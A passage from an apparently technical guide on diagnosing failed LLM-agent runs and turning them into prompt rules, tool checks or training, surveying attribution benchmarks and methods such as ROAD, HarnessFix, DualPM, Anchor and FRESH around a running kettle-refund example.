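The IBM team compared this with several optimisers on four benchmarks at three budgets. On average it scored 12.4 percentage points above the unmodified agent and 3.1 above GEPA. It also scored 2.8 points above MIPROv2, a difference that could be due to chance.

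A result on HotpotQA suggests that the comparison works much better with both passing and failing runs of the same task. With one run per training task, the method scored 57.3% and ranked fifth of eight. With three runs per task, which could include both outcomes, it scored 73.3% and ranked first. The extra runs also provided more data, so the contrast between passes and failures may not explain the whole improvement.

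David and colleagues also note that comparing failed runs with successful ones can't reveal the cause when every run of a task fails. They keep such tasks in the sample and add a separate check for defects that appear in every run.

It is less clear how much the statistics contribute. In tests with another model, removing the decision tree's results lowered scores by only 2.4 points on average. David and colleagues had planned to discard statements from trees that predicted outcomes poorly, but keeping these statements raised scores by 5.9 points. Some of the benefit therefore probably comes from the language model's general ability to judge what makes a good instruction.

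All of these experiments used the benchmarks' pass or fail verdicts. For teams without such verdicts, David and colleagues describe an alternative in which the agent repeats one task many times, the method groups the outputs by similarity, and a person or model picks the desirable group. That would replace many verdicts with one, but they don't report testing it.

### Substitutes for successful runs

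When a team has only failures, five other kinds of information can help to find the cause.

A trace may contain direct evidence of a mistake. In the kettle conversation, the order record lists PayPal as the customer's payment method, but the agent's tool call sends the money to a credit card. This conflict is visible without a successful run for comparison. Such evidence is strong, but it exists only when a mistake leaves a contradiction in the trace, so it depends on complete logs.

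Developers can also find mistakes by checking the agent's actions against its written policy. The shop's policy requires an explicit "yes" before any change, so skipping the confirmation is wrong even if it never affects the outcome. But a violation is not necessarily the cause of the failure. If the agent skips the confirmation just as often when it succeeds, enforcing the rule probably won't reduce the number of failed requests, though it may be worthwhile for other reasons.

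Replaying a run with one step changed is a more direct test of cause. Zhang, Yin and colleagues define a decisive error this way. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ(i,t) be the run that results from replacing agent i's action at step t with a correct one and continuing correctly from there. The action is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

If several actions meet this condition, the earliest counts as the cause. In practice, the annotators judged what would have happened by reading the logs.

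*AgentGrad* (Chu, Seo and colleagues, 2026) uses real replays on teams of agents. It adds a hint to the last agent's prompt, reruns the agent and checks whether the final result is now correct. If not, it tries the agent before that one, and so on. When a hint works, AgentGrad uses the difference between that agent's old and new outputs to revise the agent's prompt.

The hint comes from the correct answer or from constraints the output must satisfy, so this test of cause depends on labels. If the final agent receives the answer, it might also simply repeat it, which would hide an earlier mistake. Chu and colleagues say they are looking for an agent whose correction is enough to fix the failure, and that this differs from assigning responsibility.

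A team without labelled answers can still replay runs if the trace shows what the correct action was, as it does for the PayPal refund. The team should also repeat the unchanged run, because if the agent succeeds on 40% of attempts without the change, one success after it is weak evidence that the change helped.

Without labels, most methods rely on the diagnosing model's prior knowledge. A language model has been trained on many descriptions of refunds, web searches and programming errors, so it can compare a failed run with how its training suggests the task should go. ROAD's Analyzer, a language model that explains failed runs one at a time, relies heavily on this knowledge. Such explanations usually sound reasonable, but they can be wrong, for instance when the model has no information about a particular shop's systems.

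Failed runs also contain some useful contrast, since most of their steps are fine. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses this contrast in a method called SOAP, which represents each step by a language model's internal activations and finds the main directions in which the steps of many failed runs vary. A step that fits poorly with a chosen range of these directions gets a high error score.

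The highest score often belongs to a step after the real mistake. A wrong click early in a run can lead to error messages and failed retries that look worse than the click itself. SOAP therefore passes part of the later steps' scores back to the steps they depended on:

S′(i) = S(i) + γ × B(i)

B(i) is an average of the later steps' scores, weighted by the language model's attention from each later step to step i, and γ controls the size of the correction. On the shorter Who&When runs, the correction raised the share of correctly identified steps from 39.2% to 47.6%. OAT, the detector that learns from successful runs, correctly identified 16.7% in the same comparison.

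These results are encouraging for teams that have only failed runs, but SOAP does use some labels. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labelled runs, in which the faulty step was marked, to choose γ, the range of directions and the parts of the language model to use. On the shorter runs, using all directions instead of the chosen range reduced accuracy before the correction to 12.2%, which is worse than guessing. On the longer runs, the choice made little difference (31.0% and 33.3%).

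### How often models find the faulty step

Who&When was the first widely used test of failure attribution. Its runs come from 127 systems in which several agents work together on research questions. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking which agent and step caused each failure, and were unsure about 15–30% of their annotations before discussing them.

In the original 2025 experiments, GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5% of the time with the best method. It named the right step 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. Accuracy fell towards zero on the longest runs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

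Newer methods do much better, though most use information beyond the trace. In this table, the short runs have at most 10 steps and the long ones average about 52.

| Method | Information used besides the trace | Correct step, short runs | Correct step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | None | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5, direct prompt | None | 18.3% | 12.1% |
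| FAMAS | 20 reruns with verdicts | 23.8% | 41.4% |
| SOAP | Other failed runs, some with the faulty step marked | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace | Verified successes on other tasks, annotated errors | 58.7% | 31.0% |

The best overall result, in the last row, comes from *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which addresses how an early error cascades through later steps. Its method finds the right step in 50.0% of all runs and the right agent in 72.3%. A detector called DuoTrace learns from successful runs, as OAT does, and picks out the most unusual 20% of steps in a failed run. A language model then reads only those steps and the ones that led directly to or followed directly from them.

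DuoTrace improved all six attribution methods it was combined with, raising step accuracy by an average of 7.7 percentage points. With GPT-5, overall step accuracy rose from 16.3% to 29.9%. Leaving out most of the trace seems to help the model focus on the relevant part. However, DuoTrace's training runs had to pass a check against reference answers or success criteria. The best result also came from pairing it with CORRECT, which uses examples of errors with the faulty step marked.

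FAMAS is an older method but has the highest score on long runs, where models that only read the trace do worst. This suggests that a sandbox for rerunning failures may help the shop more than a better diagnostic prompt. But the comparison is rough, because the studies used different models and SOAP's scores come from only half of the runs. For example, CORRECT without DuoTrace found 51.6% of the faulty steps in short runs in the DuoTrace study, but 29.1% with a smaller model in the SOAP study.

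A more recent language model doesn't solve the problem by itself. *ReCast* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna, reading one step at a time, found the faulty step in 16–32% of runs, depending on which part of Who&When or TraceElephant, a similar benchmark, it was tested on. According to *DeFA* (2026), step-by-step reading on Who&When finds the exact step 22–27% of the time and comes within three steps about 60% of the time. Coming within three steps is a loose standard for short runs, since a range of three steps either way can cover most of a ten-step run.

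Knowing the correct answer to a task doesn't help much in finding the faulty step. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy on short runs from 15.3% to 25.5%, but didn't raise it on long ones. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues gave every method the answer, SOAP's accuracy on short runs fell from 47.6% to 43.4%, and its strongest competitor gained only about one point. Not having the correct answers is therefore less of an obstacle to finding the faulty step than to the other tasks that labels are used for.

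Attribution is also more useful across many failures than for a single one. In the 2025 experiments, all three prompting methods identified which of the four agents in one system made the most decisive errors, although they were often wrong about individual runs. The shop might learn that most of its failures begin with the refund tool even if it can't trust the diagnosis of any one conversation. It would still need successful runs to know whether conversations that use the refund tool fail unusually often or the tool is just used a lot.

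The benchmarks have weaknesses. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) describes Who&When as small and limited in variety, with decisive errors that tend to come early. Larger collections often contain errors that researchers inserted deliberately. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) finds that a simple classifier that sees one turn at a time matches GPT-4.1 on AFTraj, one of these larger collections. The classifier does better on inserted errors and worse on natural ones, so its ranking against GPT-4.1 depends on the mix of the two. A team should therefore test its diagnosing model on a few dozen of its own failures before trusting published scores.

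### Tracing a failure to the harness: HarnessFix

Knowing the faulty step isn't enough to repair an agent, because a repair has to change the agent's prompts, tool descriptions or code. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents HarnessFix, which connects faulty steps to these parts of the agent.

HarnessFix first has a language model convert each trace into a structured record. The record gives each step's purpose, whether the step succeeded, and what it changed in the outside world. Links between steps show where each piece of information came from and why the harness moved on to the next step. Further links point to the prompt, setting or line of code that produced the behaviour.

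A diagnosing agent starts at the final failure and follows these links backwards to collect suspicious steps. It then checks whether each step introduced the problem, passed it on or failed to catch it.

In one example from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, an agent had to request a payment. It left out the recipient's email address, even though the documentation it had just read said the address was required. The payment app rejected the request, but the harness hid the error and recorded the step as a success. Another part of the harness treated that record as proof of progress and allowed the agent to finish.

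HarnessFix identified two flaws in the harness in addition to the agent's mistake, the missing email address. The harness hid the error from the agent, and its check before finishing was weak. Looking only for the agent's mistake would have overlooked both flaws. The repair plan called for the harness to show such errors to the agent and to require evidence of a real change before accepting a task as complete. These changes could prevent many other failures besides the missing address.

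Chen and colleagues had three annotators mark the responsible step in 20 failed runs from each of four benchmarks. The diagnosing agent's accuracy depended on how much structure it received:

| Input | Correct step |
|---|---|
| Raw trace | 55.0% |
| Trace with information links | 70.0% |
| Trace with information and control links | 77.5% |
| Full structured record | 85.0% |

The improvement from 55% to 85% is good evidence that structure helps. The 85% figure is less certain, since with 80 runs its 95% interval is roughly 76–91%. It also can't be compared directly with the 50% on Who&When, because these failures were probably easier to diagnose (the raw traces already gave 55%) and HarnessFix can use the benchmark's evaluation result and the harness code.

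Better diagnosis led to better agents. HarnessFix merges similar diagnoses, as Self-Harness does with its failure clusters, and chooses from a list of repair types based on a study of 30 open-source agents. With GPT-5 mini, the repaired harnesses completed 6 to 18 percentage points more test tasks than the originals. When the team replaced the diagnosis with plain summaries of the traces, the final scores were 5 to 11 points lower. (On one benchmark with 34 test tasks, 5 points is fewer than two tasks.)

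The shop could use the diagnostic part of HarnessFix with failures alone, starting from a customer's complaint. But HarnessFix accepts a repair only if it passes on a separate validation set, which the shop doesn't have. For GAIA, a set of research questions, the validation set was 30 tasks with known answers.

### When the agent isn't at fault

Sometimes the agent did nothing wrong. The grader may have rejected a correct result, or a tool may not do what its description says.

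Faulty graders are common even in published benchmarks. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit of the checking programs for 82 tasks in the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. In 27 tasks, the program accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one. MCP-Atlas, which tests tool use, uses a language model as its judge, and in 72 of 500 tasks the judge gave different verdicts on identical input.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) examines tools that change data in four benchmarks and confirms defects in seven places. In a clinical benchmark, a tool sent the agent a message that each entry had been saved, although the designers had built the tool to save nothing. Rerunning a task doesn't expose this kind of defect, because the defect affects every run in the same way.

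These errors matter a great deal to an agent that learns from its failures. Yusen Hu's July 2026 master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, studies agents that meet each task only once, as many deployed agents do, and must carry lessons over to the next. It builds on Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), which collects such lessons in a growing text called a playbook.

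Hu first tested whether the optimiser that writes the playbook could learn from experience. One version kept a memory between tasks, and another also began with lessons from offline practice in which it could retry tasks. On AppWorld, where related tasks reuse the same app interfaces, neither reliably outperformed the corresponding version of ACE. In an experiment with a smaller model, the version with memory wrote a much longer playbook and performed worse. Hu suggests that adding lessons without pruning them may be harmful.

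The thesis then tests ACE on Toolathlon, a harder benchmark with more varied tools and tasks. Agents that used ACE did not consistently outperform agents that learned nothing. The reason wasn't clear from the scores, so Hu built an automated procedure to investigate 74 tasks that agents often failed. It compared the agents' traces with the benchmark's internal files and required evidence for each problem it reported.

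All 74 reports contained problems related to the benchmark. In 35 of them, the evidence also supported a problem with the agent. In the other 39, the audit found no supported agent problem for ACE to learn from.

Hu chose these tasks because agents often failed them, which made broken tasks more likely to be included, so the audit doesn't show what share of Toolathlon's tasks are defective. A benchmark problem also may not be why a particular run failed, especially where the agent made mistakes too. But a pool of failures has the same selection bias. If some of the shop's tools or graders are faulty, the runs they affect will be overrepresented in the pool, and an optimiser that attributes those failures to the agent will write rules to fix problems the agent doesn't have.

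The shop should therefore check its tools and graders before it changes the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends differential testing, which means rerunning the same action while changing only the agent, the harness or the environment, to find out what the failure depends on. If a correct PayPal refund also fails when a staff member enters it by hand in the sandbox, new instructions for the agent won't help. The book also recommends recording a cause as "unresolved" when the evidence fits several explanations. The shop can keep those runs in the pool for later, but shouldn't base a new rule on them.

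## Turning failures into new instructions

Once a team has a believable diagnosis, it can write the lesson down for the agent to read. The best-known early example is *Reflexion* (2023), by Shinn, Berman and colleagues. An agent attempts a task and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the trace and writes a short note about the mistake and what to do instead. The agent then retries the task with the note in its prompt. It usually keeps at most three notes at a time.

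Shinn and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as finding a spatula or cooling a pan. With notes, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 rounds. An agent that retried without notes stopped improving after six or seven rounds. On HotPotQA, an agent that saw its notes and its previous attempt gained 8 percentage points more than one that saw only its previous attempt.

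The agent could write its notes without the correct answers, but it needed a signal to try again. On HotPotQA, the signal came from comparing its answer with the correct one. In ALFWorld, a simple rule detected when the agent was repeating itself or had taken more than 30 actions, and the simulation indicated when a task was complete.

In these experiments, each note served only the task that produced it. The shop can't ask the kettle customer to start again, so it needs lessons that will help with other customers' requests.

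### How ROAD works

ROAD, the method by Temyingyong and colleagues, looks for such lessons in a whole collection of failures. It works in rounds:

1. The agent runs on a set of tasks. ROAD discards the successful runs and keeps the failed ones.
2. A language model called the Analyzer reads each failed run and writes a report, with a diagnosis of the mistake and a prescription for avoiding it.
3. A second model, the Optimizer, reads all the reports and looks for recurring problems. It turns them into a decision tree, which here means a numbered procedure with conditions, checks and a fixed order of steps.
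4. A third model, the Coach, works the tree into the agent's prompt, either by adding it or by rewriting the existing instructions around it.
5. The agent runs on the tasks again. ROAD keeps the new prompt only if it scores higher than the old one, and stops after a set number of rounds without improvement.

GPT-5 played all three roles in the experiments. The team's reason for discarding successes is that failures carry more information per run.

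One test system was a chatbot for Thailand's Social Security Office that searches a handbook and answers from the passages it finds. In one conversation, a user mentioned disability and then specified "private hospital" in the next message. The chatbot searched for "Private" and got five irrelevant passages.

The Analyzer explains such a failure. In a sample report from the paper that fits this failure well, it concludes that the agent lost the context of the previous request and recommends merging the last two turns before searching. The Optimizer then combines the report with those on other failures. The final tree has five steps: classify the request, search, check the results, answer, and fall back to an apology, a clarifying question or a human if something is missing. In the search step, the chatbot must name the benefit, the handbook section and a keyword in its query, and retry with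 synonyms if the first search fails. After the Coach rewrote the prompt around this procedure, the chatbot searched for "Disability case outpatient cost private hospital" and found the right passage.

The prescription to merge turns doesn't appear in the final prompt. The closest instruction is the one to name the benefit, which makes the chatbot look back for the word "disability". A specific lesson can therefore change a lot across the stages, so a team checking whether a particular failure has been dealt with should read the finished prompt as well as the Analyzer's report.

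In the tree for the retail agent in τ²-bench, one rule is to update the address on an order before changing the items. This is correct because changing the items locks the order. The original policy already stated that fact, and ROAD turned it into an explicit sequence. Another rule makes the agent ask for a literal "YES" and ask again if the customer answers "Okay" or "Sure". That should prevent some accidental changes, but it will annoy customers who have clearly agreed.

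A third rule seems to depart from the policy. The original instructions were to deny requests that break the policy, but under the tree the agent transfers customers who insist on an exception to the payment rules for exchanges. A higher score doesn't prove that the new instructions still match what the business wants, so someone should compare them with the written policy before deployment.

### ROAD's results

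Temyingyong and colleagues tested ROAD on τ²-bench retail with two models, and on the Social Security chatbot:

| Test | Before | Best or final result | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail tasks, o4-mini | 68.3% | 78.1% (round 2) | 9.8 points |
| Retail tasks, Qwen3-4B | 53.5% | 66.1% (round 6) | 12.6 points |
| Chatbot, successful conversations | 73.6% | 79.2% (round 3) | 5.6 points |
| Chatbot, searches that found valid passages | 86.8% | 90.6% (round 3) | 3.8 points |

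The paper's summary reports a retail improvement of about 19%, which is a relative gain rather than 19 percentage points. It matches the mean of the two models' relative gains, 14% for o4-mini and 24% for Qwen3-4B.

Progress was uneven for both models. One round after its peak, o4-mini fell to 72.8%, while Qwen3-4B reached 65.2%, dropped to 58.2% in the middle rounds and then recovered. The team suggests that o4-mini had too many constraints by round 3 and that Qwen3-4B was in an exploration phase. Chance could also explain much of this. If each score came from one attempt at each of the benchmark's roughly 115 retail tasks, its standard error was about 4 points, so a 5-point drop isn't surprising.

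### Does ROAD need labels?

Temyingyong and colleagues present ROAD as a way to improve an agent without a gold-standard data set, but it still depends on labels for most of their four jobs.

ROAD doesn't need anyone to write a correct answer for each failure, because its Analyzer works out what the agent should have done from the trace and its general knowledge. The limits of such diagnoses still apply. ROAD also doesn't need successful runs as examples, so a new team has considerably less to prepare.

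Detecting failures, the first step, still requires labels to separate them from successes. On τ²-bench, the benchmark's evaluator can do this. For the chatbot, the team compared the passage the agent retrieved with the one it should have retrieved. That expected passage is a label, even if nobody prepared it as training data.

Choosing between prompts also requires labels. With o4-mini, ROAD's round 3 prompt scored lower on the validation set than its round 2 prompt, so the team kept the round 2 version, which scored 78.1%. A team with only a folder of failed conversations would have no such scores, and would probably deploy the latest prompt without knowing that an earlier one was better.

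ROAD estimates its gains with the same kind of score, but on the same tasks that supplied the failures and were used to choose which prompts to keep. The paper reports no results on fresh tasks, so the gains are probably overestimates.

The paper also doesn't compare ROAD with a version that analyses successes as well, so it doesn't test its central idea that failures alone are a better source of lessons. Another useful comparison would have been to ask GPT-5 to rewrite the original policy as a decision tree without showing it any failures. Some of the best rules in the retail tree follow from the policy, so this rewrite alone might have produced part of the gain.

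### What successful behaviour adds

*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) makes a more direct comparison using a method called DualPM. After each block of 20 tasks, a language model reviews the runs and drafts lessons about what worked and what didn't. It then merges these into two lists of up to ten lessons each. The agent sees every lesson in whichever lists are switched on.

The experiment used GPT-5.5 and requests that need several tools, which the agent has to find with a search function. Four simulated users each sent 200 requests. The first 20 served to produce the initial lessons, which left 720 test runs per condition:

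| Lessons shown | Needed tools found | Correct share of tool calls | Turns per task | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 50.5% | 6.1 | 68.1% |
| From failures | 81.0% | 49.0% | 6.3 | 71.0% |
| From successes | 78.7% | 56.2% | 5.4 | 72.2% |
| Both | 81.1% | 53.7% | 5.5 | 73.2% |

All three kinds of memory improved the answers. The differences in accuracy among the three were not statistically significant, so this experiment doesn't show that success lessons lead to more correct answers than failure lessons do.

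In this study, failure lessons made the agent look for more of the tools it needed, while success lessons made it work more efficiently. In one task that needed ten pieces of evidence, the agent without memory searched once and chose only 20% of the right tools. With failure lessons, it searched five times and chose 80% of them, but took ten turns. With success lessons, it also chose 80% and took five turns. None of the versions got the final answer fully right. Across all tasks, failure lessons used about 17% more tokens than success lessons, including the tokens used to write them.

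These results are fairly encouraging for a shop with only failures, but DualPM's "failure only" condition doesn't match the shop's situation. The lessons come from individual steps, so a run that succeeded overall could still supply a failure lesson. The feedback was also unusually good. The reflecting model never saw the correct answers, but the simulated tools returned a result only when a call matched the answer key, and an error message otherwise, so every tool response labelled that step as right or wrong. The shop's refund tool doesn't return an error when it sends money to the wrong account.

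### Testing each lesson before keeping it

Another comparison comes from Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*. Their method, Anchor, tests whether a lesson changes the decision that it came from. After a run, a language model picks up to five important steps, labels each as a success or a mistake, and writes a lesson for it. Anchor then returns to the situation just before that step and measures the probability of each possible action, once without the lesson, P(a), and once with it, Q(a). It measures the size of the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

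M = ½ Σ P(a) log₂[P(a)/A(a)] + ½ Σ Q(a) log₂[Q(a)/A(a)]

where A(a) is the average of P(a) and Q(a). M is 0 if the lesson changes nothing and at most 1 bit.

Suppose the shop's agent is about to refund the kettle. Without a lesson, it chooses the credit card with probability 0.7 and PayPal with probability 0.3. With the lesson "check how the customer paid", the probabilities become 0.2 and 0.8, and M is about 0.19 bits. Anchor keeps a lesson drawn from a mistake if M is at least 0.12 and the lesson either lowers the probability of the mistaken action by at least 0.1 or makes another action the most likely. A lesson drawn from a success has to make the successful action more likely.

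The check on direction matters because some lessons make the original mistake more likely. Most of the 2,785 candidate lessons from ALFWorld barely changed the agent's choice of action, but some of the others had this harmful effect.

Yin and colleagues built up lessons from 200 ALFWorld tasks and then tested the agent, based on Qwen3.5-27B, on 402 others:

| Lessons available | Tasks completed |
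|---|---|
| None | 61.19% |
| All lessons, untested | 73.38% |
| Tested lessons from mistakes | 83.83% |
| Tested lessons from successes | 86.82% |
| Tested lessons from both | 96.27% |

The gap between the mistakes-only and successes-only versions is 12 tasks out of 402, which could easily be chance. The version with both kinds of lessons solved 50 more tasks than the mistakes-only version, a difference too large to dismiss as chance. So in this experiment, discarding lessons from successes substantially reduced the number of tasks solved.

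Keeping untested lessons hurt the agent more than leaving out lessons from successes. The agent did about 10 points better with only the tested lessons from mistakes than with every lesson from both mistakes and successes. A team that can't get successful runs may therefore gain more from discarding useless lessons than it loses by having no successes to learn from.

As in DualPM, these lessons describe single steps, and some of the corrections may come from runs that eventually succeeded. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. The shop could instead sample the next action 20 times with the lesson and 20 times without it, and count how often the agent picks the credit card. This would be safe because the agent would only propose the refund, not issue it. In ALFWorld, Anchor uses only the first token of each action, but the shop would have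 to compare complete tool calls, because a refund to a card and a refund to PayPal would probably start the same way.

### Lessons from whole failed runs

*Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates runs by their final outcome, which is closer to the shop's situation. It studies skills, which are folders of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work, such as editing spreadsheets. One group of language models proposes edits from failed runs, and another proposes edits from successful runs. The method then merges the edits into one skill.

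The team tested skills built from failures, successes or both. They used two Qwen models to write and use the skills, and started either from a skill written by people or from one that a model had drafted. Averaging their results over all these combinations gives the following gains over the starting skill:

| Source of edits | Spreadsheet tasks like those in training | Different tasks, answering questions about tables |
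|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | +8.5 points | +9.9 points |
| Successful runs | +6.6 points | +15.0 points |
| Both | +8.2 points | +19.6 points |

Discarding the successes did not reduce performance on familiar tasks, but it halved the average gain on different tasks. Individual results on the different tasks ranged from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of 58. In a separate experiment on mathematics, failures gave the most consistent improvement, while skills for reading documents mostly did best when they drew on both successes and failures.

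The failure-only skills in this study had an advantage over anything the shop could write, because the models that read failed runs could compare the agent's output with the correct one and test a fix before proposing it. They also dropped failures they couldn't explain. These results show what a team can learn from failures when it has the correct answers, so a team without those answers should expect less.

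FRESH, a memory system that Li, Song and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning from Failures*, stores successes and failures from tool-using agents in a graph that links each failed action to its cause, the check that was missing and a repair. When the team removed the failure memories and kept the successes, performance fell on both τ-bench's airline tasks and AppWorld. Failures therefore contain useful information that successes don't. But the team didn't test failures alone, so the experiment can't show how much performance would fall without the successes.

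FRESH suggests a way to reduce the loss. In one example, a customer asks to cancel a flight if the booking is eligible. The agent looks up the booking correctly, then tries to cancel it without checking eligibility, and the airline's system rejects the request. FRESH marks the cancellation as a mistake but keeps the lookup as a good example. ROAD's Analyzer is asked only what went wrong, but the shop could also ask it which steps in each failed conversation were worth repeating. This would give the shop some lessons from successful steps, but none about how to finish tasks the agent never completes.

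### General rules and specific cases

The kettle failure could lead to a narrow lesson, such as "refund kettle orders to PayPal", or a general one, such as "before issuing a refund, look up how the customer paid". The narrow lesson would be wrong for a customer who paid by card. But general lessons can also be wrong outside the situation they came from. One of DualPM's lessons from file-handling tasks was to trust a tool that reports success, without checking again. That saves time when the tool is reliable, but it would do harm with the clinical tool described earlier, which reported saving entries and saved nothing.

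How often a lesson recurs is a useful guide to how general the rule should be. Trace2Skill's merging step favours edits that arise independently from several runs and drops one-off fixes. *SCOPE* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to judge whether a new guideline is a general principle. If the model is at least 85% confident that it is, the agent keeps the guideline for later tasks. Otherwise the agent uses it only for the rest of the current task. On GAIA, this sorting raised the number of solved tasks from 62 to 68 out of 165. The improvement is small, but the approach is sensible when a lesson comes from a single failure.

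Broad lessons seem to carry over to other work. In *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens*, lessons from another user with mostly different requests raised agents' answer accuracy from 72% to 75%. Lessons from the same user's earlier requests raised it to 78%.

The shop could reasonably write a general rule when several unrelated conversations show the same mistake or when the written policy already implies the rule. A lesson from one conversation should state when it applies. It should also leave out names, order numbers and amounts, as FRESH does, so that the agent can't copy them into another customer's request.

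### Prose or a decision tree

ROAD's new prompts differed from the old ones in content as well as format, so its results don't show that decision trees work better than prose. The corrective statements in David and colleagues' method are ordinary sentences, and they also raised scores.

A tree makes most sense for procedures whose steps must happen in sequence, such as authenticating a customer, reading the order, confirming the change and then making it. It is a poor fit for judgements such as how to calm an angry customer. Trees and other strict instructions can also make an agent too rigid. Pei and colleagues tested the same kind of guidelines in different places. The agent made fewer errors with the guidelines in the user's message than in the system prompt (1,000 compared with 1,461), but it also solved fewer tasks (41% compared with 46%). The team found that the agent followed the guidelines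 too closely and gave up early. It solved the fewest tasks, 36%, when the guidelines were split between the two places.

Methods also differ on how to phrase a lesson. The prompt in *Ask Only When Needed* (2026) asks for the correct way forward and forbids any diagnosis of what went wrong. DualPM keeps a reason, some evidence and a description of when the lesson applies. FRESH sorts its advice into things to do, avoid, check and repair. Nobody has compared these formats directly, but FRESH's is easy to apply to the kettle:

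- Do: read the payment method on the order before proposing a refund.
- Avoid: choosing a card just because it is in the customer's account.
- Check: the customer has seen the destination of the refund and said yes.
- Repair: if a refund has gone to the wrong place, tell the customer and transfer them to a human.

The right amount of detail also depends on the model. Ni and colleagues found that a human-written spreadsheet skill raised a large Qwen model's score from 28% to 48% but lowered a smaller one's from 19% to 10%. If the shop switches to a cheaper model, its old instructions may no longer help.

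### Always shown or retrieved

A team can show the agent every lesson with every request, or retrieve only the lessons that seem relevant. Retrieval shortens the prompt but adds a step that can fail. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) finds that similar but wrong skills make it much harder for an agent to choose the right one. Even with the right skill, the agent may fail because it uses the skill superficially or runs into a problem the skill doesn't solve.

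When the list of lessons is short, showing the agent all of them works about as well as retrieving the relevant ones. On EvoMemBench, a benchmark for agent memory, DualPM completed 69.8% of tool-use tasks without retrieval. ReasoningBank, which retrieves lessons from similar earlier tasks, completed 68.5%, and an agent with no memory completed 45%. Ni and colleagues also report that one merged skill did better than ReasoningBank-style retrieval.

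Li and colleagues tested a long, fixed block of training experience that the agent saw on every task. With a mid-sized Gemma model on the airline tasks, the block tripled the length of the prompts, from about 60,000 tokens to 187,000. The average success rate rose from 49% to 53%, but the share of tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts fell from 35% to 25%. That drop is only two of the 20 test tasks, so it's weak evidence of harm. FRESH, which retrieves a short selection instead, used 70,000 tokens, averaged 54% success and completed 40% of tasks in all four attempts.

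The shop has one policy and a few kinds of request, so it can start by showing the agent all its lessons. DualPM's limit of ten failure lessons, or about 5,000 tokens, is a reasonable starting point. A shop that sells many different kinds of product might retrieve product-specific advice but always show the rules about money and identity.

### When code should replace an instruction

An instruction only makes a mistake less likely. The retail policy that ROAD started from already required that refunds for returned items go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. An agent that ignores this rule once may ignore it again after it is reworded. For some rules it's better to change the tool or add a check that the agent can't skip.

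FRESH has such a check, called a policy and precondition gate. When the agent proposes a risky action, the gate compares it with the policy and the latest data from the tools, then allows it, sends it back for revision, blocks it or transfers the customer to a human. In an ablation on airline tasks, where many actions have strict conditions, removing the gate hurt performance more than removing any other part. With the Gemma model, the full system raised accuracy on data-changing actions from 12% to 54%, although the gate wasn't the only reason.

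Code is a good choice when a program can check the condition from reliable data and a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo. Both are true of the kettle refund. The shop's refund tool could read the payment method from the order, so that the agent can't choose an arbitrary card. The tool would need exceptions, since accepting only the original method would block permitted refunds to gift cards. Before switching on a new check, the shop can run it over its full log, without rerunning the agent, to see which past refunds it would have blocked. Staff then need to review only those refunds.

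The kettle customer's address problem is harder to fix with code, because a program can't tell from the database which address she meant. The shop could make the tool display both addresses before any change, but the agent would still have to understand her request or ask her. This lesson therefore belongs in the agent's instructions.

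## Training model weights on failed runs

If the shop's agent keeps breaking a rule that its prompt states clearly, the team could train the model itself to make the mistake less often.

Changing the prompt is usually a better first step than training the weights. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026) gives three reasons: changing a prompt avoids the computation needed for training, works with only a few experiences, and produces a result people can read. A prompt is also easier to correct, because the shop can delete one bad line and keep the rest. Removing a bad lesson from a model's weights means going back to an earlier copy, which loses the good lessons learned since then.

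Training may also help when a skill is hard to put into words, and it may let a small, cheap model work without a very long prompt. But the team needs traces that record the model's exact inputs and outputs, and either access to the weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning. The training methods below use hundreds or thousands of runs, and several also need a sandbox for new attempts.

Shalev and colleagues train a separate model, the reflector, to read a few of an agent's runs and write a better prompt for the agent, while the agent's weights stay fixed. The reflector's reward is the agent's average score when it replays the same tasks with the new prompt. In two simulated environments, trained reflectors wrote better prompts than an untrained one for most of the new kinds of task. People can read the lessons because they are written in the prompt, but the method needs tasks that the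 agent can repeat and a program that scores them.

### What a penalty on a failed answer does

The most direct way to train on a failure is to make the model less likely to repeat it. A language model gives each possible next token v a raw score z(v), known as a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum runs over all tokens u

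Suppose y is the failed answer, and training lowers log p(y). With learning rate η, one step changes the logits as follows:

- Failed answer: Δz(y) = −η × (1 − p(y))
- Every other answer: Δz(v) = +η × p(v)

Suppose the destination of the kettle refund is a single choice. The agent picks the credit card, which is wrong, with probability 0.60, and two other destinations with probabilities 0.30 and 0.10. With a learning rate of 1, the logits change by −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its logit's change gives 0.402, 0.405 and 0.111, and dividing by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12.

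Repeating the penalty on the same failure continues the trend:

| | Credit card (failed) | Next favourite | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After 1 step | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| After 2 steps | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
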